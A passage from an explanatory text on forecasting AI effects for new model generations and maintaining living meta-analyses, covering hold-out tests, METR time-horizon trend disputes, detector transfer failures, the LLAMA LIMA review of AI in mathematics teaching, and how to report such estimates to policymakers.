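A change in the kind of product is harder to allow for. All six trials might concern chatbots that answer questions, while next year's product is an agent that completes whole tasks and can run several at once. Even the outcome measure, such as time per task, may stop working, as METR's later trial showed. The regression has no term for such a change, but the analyst can reserve some probability for it, as in the robust prior. If the official gives a one-in-five chance that the regression line is irrelevant, and for that case uses the same vague distribution as before, centred on 0.61, the interval becomes −0.20 to 1.42, or from somewhat slower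 work to a fourfold speed-up. Someone who finds this too wide to be useful would do better to wait for a first trial of the new model, which would narrow the interval far more than any refinement of the forecast.

### Hiding the newest generation

An analyst can test how well a method forecasts by hiding the newest generation's results, predicting them from the older generations, recording the error and checking whether the predicted interval contained the result. Repeating this for earlier generations gives more than one score. The table shows this for the fourth, fifth and sixth invented trials, each predicted only from the trials before it.

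| Method | Prediction for the newest trial (result 0.50) | Typical error over three trials | Intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier trials | 0.20 | 0.23 | 1 of 3 |
| Half weight for each year of age | 0.24 | 0.21 | 2 of 3 |
| Latest trial carried forward | 0.30 | 0.19 | 3 of 3 |
| Linear trend | 0.40 | 0.13 | 3 of 3 |

The typical error is the root mean square of the three errors. Even a perfect forecast of the true effect would have a typical error of about 0.10 here, because each hidden result has its own sampling error. For the same reason, the intervals have to account for the hidden trial's sampling variance as well as the uncertainty of the prediction. The trend predicts best, as expected, because the data were invented to rise. Three tests are far too few to verify that a 95% interval contains the hidden result 95% of the time.

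When testing predictions on a hidden generation, the analyst has to hide every study of that generation, since one leaked result on the same model reveals most of the answer. The analyst must also choose settings such as the half-life using only earlier generations. Capability scores can leak information too, because an index refitted last month already reflects the hidden models. The comparison should also include simple rules, such as carrying the latest result forward, because a complicated model that can't beat them isn't worth using.

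### Published forecasts of AI performance

Nobody has enough uplift trials to run this test properly, but benchmark results are plentiful. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of forecasting the benchmark scores of frontier models. They sorted 38 models into four groups by release date, fitted each method on the earliest group to predict the next, then added that group to the data and repeated the process.

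Two of the methods predicted benchmark scores directly, from release date or from training compute. The other four first predicted a general measure of capability and then converted it into a benchmark score. That measure was either a single factor extracted from many benchmarks or Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer. The most accurate method used release date to predict the common factor and then the factor to predict the score, with a typical error of 8.2 percentage points. A method that used Elo came second, with an error of 9.5 points. Direct prediction gave errors of 12.5 points from release date and 11.9 from compute. The scores cover only the few models that were at the frontier when they came out, so small differences between methods mean little.

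The two-step route could also help with uplift. Hundreds of models have a date and a capability score, so the first step would have plenty of data even if the second had only a dozen trials. The final interval has to include the uncertainty from both steps.

Pimpale and colleagues then made forecasts for January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, they predicted scores of 54% for models in a simple setup and 87% for models in setups that developers had optimised for the test. That 33-point gap comes entirely from how people configure the models, so a forecast that doesn't specify the system tested could be wrong by that much even if it got the trend right. They also warned that their forecasts might be too low because their method ignored the compute that reasoning models use while answering.

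### Exponential growth or a curve that levels off

Researchers still disagree about the shape of the trend in one of the best-known datasets in AI forecasting. METR measured each model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a human expert takes) that the model completes half the time, and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR considered an S-shaped curve but reported that its turning point would lie far in the future. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits such a curve to the same 15 leading models and puts the turning point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

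Much of the disagreement comes from how each side measures error. METR fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, so predicting two minutes for a one-minute model counts as much as predicting 200 minutes for a 100-minute model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, which makes the 100-minute error count 10,000 times as much as the one-minute error. Their S-curve therefore follows the last few models closely and almost ignores the early ones. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's line, but METR's line was not meant to minimise that quantity. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and both sides judged their fit on the same data they used to fit their models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge all this and say they aim to show how fragile the exponential forecast is.

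An S-curve of this type reaches its turning point at half its ceiling. The leading models of mid-2025 had horizons of one to two hours, so a turning point then would put the ceiling at around two to four hours. By late 2026, the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so growth did not level off at that ceiling.

Ge and colleagues' second model multiplies two S-curves, one for base models and one for the ability to reason before answering, and places their turning points in November 2024 and June 2026. When a new technology takes off as the previous one levels out, the product of their curves can look exponential for years. Continued growth then depends on another such technology arriving, and we can't tell from past data whether one will. The second model and METR's line gave similar forecasts until about July 2026, so earlier results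 were of little use for choosing between them. The fast progress since then favours METR's line.

### When one release breaks the pattern

Evidence can lose relevance in jumps, rather than gradually as every method so far assumes. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) found such a case in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT. They then trained detectors to recognise the rewrites, with each detector set to wrongly flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

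Journals usually have to judge text from a new model with a detector trained on older ones. Tested this way, detectors caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 new versions. They caught 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, a model from Meta. The loss was not consistently larger for older training models. A detector trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of rewrites by any OpenAI version from GPT-5 onward. One trained only on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of rewrites by the much later Qwen3.8.

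Adding the new model to the training data only partly fixed the problem. A detector trained on all 23 versions missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, whereas one trained on Muse-Glimmer alone missed under 3%. Similarly, a pooled average represents an unusual new model poorly because the older models outnumber it.

These detectors would have passed a hold-out test on a typical release, which is a reason to report the worst error as well as the average. The two failures in 20 transitions also suggest a starting value of about 10% for $w$, the probability that old evidence is irrelevant, with an interval from 1% to 32%. That figure applies to detectors of rewritten abstracts from one journal, and uplift or jailbreak results may fail to carry over to new models more or less often.

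Nakajima and Mizuno also found that differences in vocabulary were a better guide to how well detection transferred between versions than the time between releases. The more the vocabulary of two versions' rewrites differed, the worse detection transferred (a rank correlation of −0.85), even after they adjusted for time. The two versions on which the detectors failed were the two whose vocabulary had moved furthest from their nearest predecessor's. A reviewer could set discounts in the same way, by running old and new models on a small set of shared prompts and giving less weight to studies of old models that behave less like the new ones. Vocabulary is a natural measure for detecting text, but for uplift or misbehaviour the reviewer would first have to find out which differences in behaviour predict a change in the effect.

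## Keeping a synthesis up to date and reporting it to policymakers

A forecast for next year's model needs revising when the first studies of that model come out, so someone has to keep collecting new studies. In a living meta-analysis, a team repeats its literature search on a fixed, published schedule, refits its statistical model to all the studies it has found, and releases the result as a new numbered version.

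### How one team updates its estimate

Four researchers at the University of Education Freiburg run *LLAMA LIMA*, the living meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics teaching. They published the first version in January 2026 and have released another every two months since.

Work on version 6, dated November 2026, began on 1 October with searches of two publication databases, Scopus by keyword and OpenAlex by meaning. To qualify, a study needed students whose teaching involved generative AI, a control group without it, and a measure of mathematics performance. Two researchers coded each study and settled disagreements by consensus. When a study looked untrustworthy, for instance because it cited papers that don't exist, every team member examined it independently. If doubts remained, the team wrote to its authors and left the study out if nobody replied.

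Version 6 added five studies and removed two, for a total of 37 studies, 74 effects and 6,061 participants. The team removed one study because it no longer met their rule about AI use in control groups, which they had tightened after seeing borderline cases. They removed the other for containing another group's data without acknowledgement, which they learned only because somebody alerted them.

Some studies contribute several effects, so the team uses a multilevel model with terms for studies and for effects within studies. The model is Bayesian, with a prior (starting belief) for the mean effect that is a normal distribution centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, wide enough to have little influence. When the team halved or doubled the widths of its priors, the estimate stayed between 0.50 and 0.52.

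The pooled effect is 0.52 (95% credible interval 0.32 to 0.72), down from 0.57 in version 5. The drop is small compared with the width of the interval. It comes from a change in the set of studies, so it is not evidence that AI has become less useful to students.

The Freiburg team's version notes list every study added or removed, every change of method, and the dates of the next search (December) and the next version (January 2027). In *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)*, Akl, Khabsa and colleagues (2024) ask for this information in all living reviews, along with a plan for ending the updates or a statement that none exists. The Freiburg team intends to stop eventually but has set no date.

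### What the Bayes factor of 1.66 means for newer models

The team also tests moderators, which are study characteristics that might change the size of the effect. One is the "state of technology", meaning the year of the AI model or, if a study named no model, the year of the teaching. For each moderator the team calculates a Bayes factor, the probability of the data under a statistical model that includes the moderator divided by their probability under one without it. The factor for the state of technology is 1.66, so someone who initially gave a 50% probability that the year matters would raise it to 62%.

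A factor of 1.66 is almost no evidence in either direction. Evidence that newer models work no better would need a factor well below 1. The analysis also doesn't test for a trend, because it treats the years as separate categories in no particular order, so a steady rise would count for no more than an erratic pattern of the same size. The estimate is 0.42 for 2022 technology, 0.52 for 2023 and 0.74 for 2025 (0.40 to 1.06), but the interval for 2024, from 0.11 to 0.70, is lower than the one for 2023.

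The higher figure for 2025 may also have little to do with the models. Five of the nine studies with 2025 or 2026 technology taught primary-school or younger children, compared with seven of the 28 earlier ones. Effects were larger at that age (0.83, against 0.33 in secondary schools). Because the team fitted each moderator separately, its results can't separate the effect of age from that of newer technology. Two of the three largest effects from 2025 technology, 1.87 and 1.46, come from studies of 29 and 51 young children by overlapping groups of researchers.

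Only one study used 2026 technology. It tested a chatbot with 83 children with dyslexia and found an effect of 1.28. The statistical model's estimate for 2026 is 0.61 because it pulls a lone result strongly toward the results from other years. The estimate for the newest AI models is therefore based mostly on evidence about older ones.

### A meta-analysis that nobody could update

In May 2025 Wang and Fan published a conventional meta-analysis of 51 studies in a Nature Portfolio journal, reporting that ChatGPT had a large positive effect on learning performance (g = 0.867). Six days later, Bartoš, Martinková and Wagenmakers (2025) reanalysed the same data in *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*. They found that correcting for publication bias greatly reduced the effects and removed the evidence for a benefit.

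A separate critique, *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT*, reported many errors in the numbers that Wang and Fan had taken from the original studies. It urged the editors to consider a retraction, after two weeks of correspondence with Wang and Fan had failed to resolve the problems. The editors retracted Wang and Fan's paper on 22 April 2026, nearly a year after publication, citing "discrepancies in the meta-analysis". According to *LLAMA LIMA*, the reanalysis received only a fraction of the attention that the retracted paper did.

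*39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit by Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor in Indiana, who identified 39 meta-analyses of AI in education. All 39 reported benefits. O'Neill examined 14 of them and found serious flaws, although the 14 had more than 3,000 citations between them and were gaining about 200 a month. One study in these meta-analyses compared nursing students who had three hours a week with an instructor using AI to students who had no sessions. Pooling such a study measures the effect of extra teaching, whichever AI model the instructor used.

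A living meta-analysis can contain the same mistakes, but its team can correct them in the next version, as the Freiburg team did when it removed two studies. The team also checked its results for publication bias and found weak evidence against such bias. However, the bias-adjusted effect of 0.50 has an interval from 0.00 to 0.72, so the benefit is less certain than the headline interval suggests.

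### How quickly different claims age

How often a meta-analyst should update a synthesis depends on how fast the evidence goes out of date. Iacono took 40 publications and measured how old the newest AI model in each was on the publication date. The median age was 281 days (range 11 to 939), with medians of 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints. In 35 of the 40, the developer had already released a successor to at least one model family tested. Only three publications had rerun any tests on a successor. The sample was hand-picked, so it can't show how common the problem is.

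Iacono argues that the model's age matters less than the type of claim, and proposes four types.

| Type of claim | Examples | How quickly it ages |
|---|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | Accuracy, "AI can't do X" | Fast, after any major successor |
| Behaviour of a deployed product | Refusals, use of tools, cost | Fast, when the product or its policies change |
| Error patterns and mechanisms | Types of mistake, effects of prompts | Varies, since a pattern may outlast a score |
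| Effects on people and institutions | Learning, trust, adoption | Often slower, but still tied to the model |

Most jailbreak and misbehaviour rates belong in the second row of the table, and classroom effects in the fourth. Updating every two months may therefore be too often for a synthesis on mathematics teaching and not often enough for one on jailbreaks. Nobody has tested whether the four types of claim go out of date as proposed in the table, or whether different reviewers would classify the same claim the same way.

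### What should trigger an update

Updating a synthesis after every model release isn't practical. GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.5 appeared within eight days in July 2026, and none came with a classroom trial. A release adds no evidence but changes which decisions the existing evidence applies to, so the meta-analyst can respond by changing the label on the estimate.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
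| A journal retracts an included study | Remove it, refit the model and publish at once |
| Developers release a new generation, with no studies yet | Keep the estimate, and mark it as indirect for the new models |
| The first study of the new generation appears | Refit, and report that generation separately |
| A developer withdraws a tested model | Keep the study, note that nobody can repeat it, and end any advice about buying that model |

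The protocol for a living review of drugs for psychosis, *Trace amine-associated receptor 1 (TAAR1) agonists for psychosis*, sets a rule that requires less work. The team checks for new evidence every three months but updates the review only if the evidence is likely to change the findings substantially. For AI, reviewers using this rule need to check the newest generation's own estimate as well as the pooled mean, because the first few studies of a new generation barely move the pooled mean.

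Developers often withdraw AI models before, or soon after, biomedical papers that use them are published. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, used a language model to find named AI models in the abstracts of biomedical papers. They counted 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers. In 42% of these, the developer had already withdrawn the model or was due to do so within two years of publication. Of 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5, 57 came out after Anthropic had withdrawn it. Once a model is withdrawn, a synthesis team can check a disputed result only by reanalysing saved data, and can no longer use the model to link old experiments to new ones.

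For results that will quickly go out of date, Iacono suggests that researchers choose a small set of test cases in advance and rerun them on each important new model. This would work well for a jailbreak study, where rerunning 50 difficult requests is easy, but not for a study of a term of lessons, which a school can't rerun.

### Why many living reviews stop

Living reviews can fall behind their planned update schedules. *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) examined 25 reviews in June 2023. Thirteen had received no updates, and only four had received more than one. Authors had promised updates every four to six months for six reviews, but kept to that schedule for only one. The 16 treatment and prevention reviews that were still officially living had accounted for 118 relevant trials and missed about 119 more.

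The authors they interviewed blamed editorial delays, lost funding, fading commitment and the burden of screening search results. Even without those problems, a typical version took about five months from search to publication, and some AI models are superseded in that time. *Toward Living Narrative Reviews* (Fok, Siu and Weld, 2025) reports that eleven computing survey authors considered updating valuable but said continuous updating was unmanageable and brought them little academic credit.

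Some teams do keep their reviews up to date. *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review* (Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues, 2024) describes two years of monthly searches with three full updates. Searching often and publishing less often is sensible, provided readers can see what the latest searches found.

Readers also need a way to tell a living review from an abandoned one. *Methods of conduct and reporting of living systematic reviews*, the plan for a survey of such reviews, treats a review as no longer living once three times its planned update interval has passed without an update. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* (Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues, 2026) summarises a survey of 76 reviews. Of those with a stated schedule, 42% had passed that limit, and none of the 76 carried a notice that it had ended. For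 *LLAMA LIMA*, the limit would be six months without a new version.

### Repeated analysis and false alarms

Each update to a living meta-analysis is another chance for a false positive. Suppose AI has no effect on learning, and a ministry plans to change its policy as soon as the meta-analysis finds a statistically significant effect in either direction. If each version adds the same amount of evidence and is tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 8% by the second version, 14% by the fifth and 19% by the tenth. Testing each of five versions at about the 1.6% level keeps the overall chance at 5%.

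Natarajan and colleagues report that whether to correct for repeated analyses depends on the review's purpose. A review that only describes the best current evidence doesn't need a correction, but one that triggers a recommendation when its result crosses a threshold may need one. Bayesian methods don't remove the problem for the ministry. Given a reasonable prior, a credible interval keeps its meaning however often the team recalculates it, but acting the first time it excludes zero still produces more false alarms than checking it once.

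Standard corrections for repeated updates to a synthesis assume that each update adds evidence about one fixed effect. If newer models work better, a threshold for the pooled mean may control false alarms but be crossed years late. A ministry would do better to set its threshold in advance for the estimate on recent models, even though that means waiting for enough studies of them.

*How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive* (Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) suggests ending a living review once its estimates are stable or its question no longer matters. A stable pooled mean is a poor reason to stop if it covers several model generations, because it can stay stable even while the effect is rising. An analyst can instead freeze the estimate for a generation that people have stopped using, publish it as a historical result, and keep searching for studies of its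 successors. If the money runs out, a dated notice that updating has ended takes a few minutes to write and prevents readers from mistaking an old result for a current one.

### What automation can do

Language models can already do much of the repetitive work. Natarajan and colleagues describe a simulation in which GPT-4o screened titles and abstracts, cutting the workload by 65% to 85% without missing any study that humans eventually included. In another test, GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus each extracted data from papers. They agreed on 87% of items, and 94% of those were correct. On the remaining items, accuracy was 76% after each model had criticised the other's answers. Overall, roughly one item in twelve was wrong. Those models date from 2024, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

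Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOSYNTHESIS*, built a system of language-model agents that performs a whole meta-analysis from a question in plain English. They tested it on the question Hölbling and colleagues had studied, whether language models are more persuasive than people. The system found five of the seven studies in the human review, missed one in its search and couldn't download another. Of the three studies it added, one was newer than the human review and one was a preprint outside the sources that review had searched. The third should not have been included because it measured whether people preferred AI messages, not whether the messages persuaded them.

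The system's pooled effect was 0.143 (0.059 to 0.226), compared with 0.020 in the human review. Taherinezhad and colleagues call this close agreement because differences of up to 0.20 are accepted in reanalyses. That tolerance is generous here, because the human review found essentially no difference between AI and people, while the automated one found a statistically significant advantage for AI. A policymaker would read those as conflicting answers. Part of the gap may arise because the system was asked to compare AI messages with "non-LLM or human-authored" ones, which could include weaker comparisons.

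Better AI models should make fewer search and extraction errors, but they can't recover a model version or test date that the original researchers never recorded. People still have to decide whether two studies address the same question, and a system that pools every study it can read would automate the mistakes O'Neill found. A sensible arrangement is for software to search weekly and propose new rows of data, and for a person to check each row before it enters the analysis.

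### Reporting to someone who has to decide

An official needs to know which systems the evidence covers, how widely the effect varies, what the newest evidence shows, and when to stop relying on the answer. A short table can hold these details, and this one uses version 6 of *LLAMA LIMA*.

| What to report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Comparison | Mathematics performance of students taught with generative AI, against students without it |
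| Systems | Technology from 2021 to 2026, with 28 of 37 studies using 2024 or earlier |
| Last search | 1 October 2026 |
| Pooled effect | 0.52 (0.32 to 0.72) |
| Prediction interval for a new study | −0.33 to 1.37 |
| Newest year with several studies | 2025: 0.74 (0.40 to 1.06), eight studies |
| Directness | Indirect for products released in 2026 or later |
| Expires | When version 7 appears, or at the end of May 2027 |

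The published paper gives no prediction interval, but its figures allow a rough one. The standard deviation between studies is 0.42 and the standard error of the mean is about 0.10, so the interval is

$$0.52 \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.42^2+0.10^2} = 0.52 \pm 0.85$$

An official who doesn't think in standard deviations can be told that the pooled effect would move an average student to about the 70th percentile of a class taught without AI, with a prediction interval from the 37th percentile to the 91st. The range is wider across education as a whole. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* pooled 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses and, after adjusting for publication bias, found an average effect of 0.196 with a prediction interval from −1.521 to 1.908. Reporting only the average would hide the possibility of serious harm.

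Guideline panels use GRADE to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. They lower the rating by one or two levels when the evidence is indirect, meaning that its participants, intervention, comparison or outcome differ from those in the decision. A trial of a 2023 chatbot is direct evidence for an auditor who wants to know what schools gained from it in 2023, but indirect evidence for an official buying a 2027 product. The comparison may be indirect too, because the control groups used no AI, while many students now have it at home. Giving old studies less weight, as in the previous section, changes the pooled estimate, but the report also needs to label the evidence as indirect so that the official knows the estimate still describes a different product.

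The official should also see the result for the planned use. In version 6, the effect was 0.68 when AI supplemented a teacher and 0.09 (−0.35 to 0.52) in the four studies where it replaced one. The evidence that this distinction matters (Bayes factor 61) was far stronger than the evidence that the year of the technology does. Because the comparison is between studies, other differences between them may contribute.

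A press release might reduce all this to one sentence:

> Research shows that generative AI improves students' mathematics learning (g = 0.52).

The sentence names no models, no dates and no comparison, and it turns an average of past studies into a general fact about AI. Gringras and Salahshoor found that about half of the abstracts they audited made claims of this breadth. A corrected version takes a paragraph:

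> In 37 studies found by October 2026, students taught mathematics with generative AI scored an average of 0.52 standard deviations higher than students taught without it (95% credible interval 0.32 to 0.72). Effects varied widely, and the effect in a new study could range from a moderate loss to a very large gain (−0.33 to 1.37). The average across eight studies of 2025 technology was 0.74 (0.40 to 1.06), but half of them involved children of primary-school age or younger, who generally gained more. Only one study used 2026 technology, so the evidence for products now on sale is indirect. This summary is valid until the next version appears, which is due in January 2027, and no later than May 2027.

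The May date follows the rule of three missed intervals. An official whose contract starts after that date can ask the analysts for a new summary before signing and include a small trial of the new product in the contract's first term.
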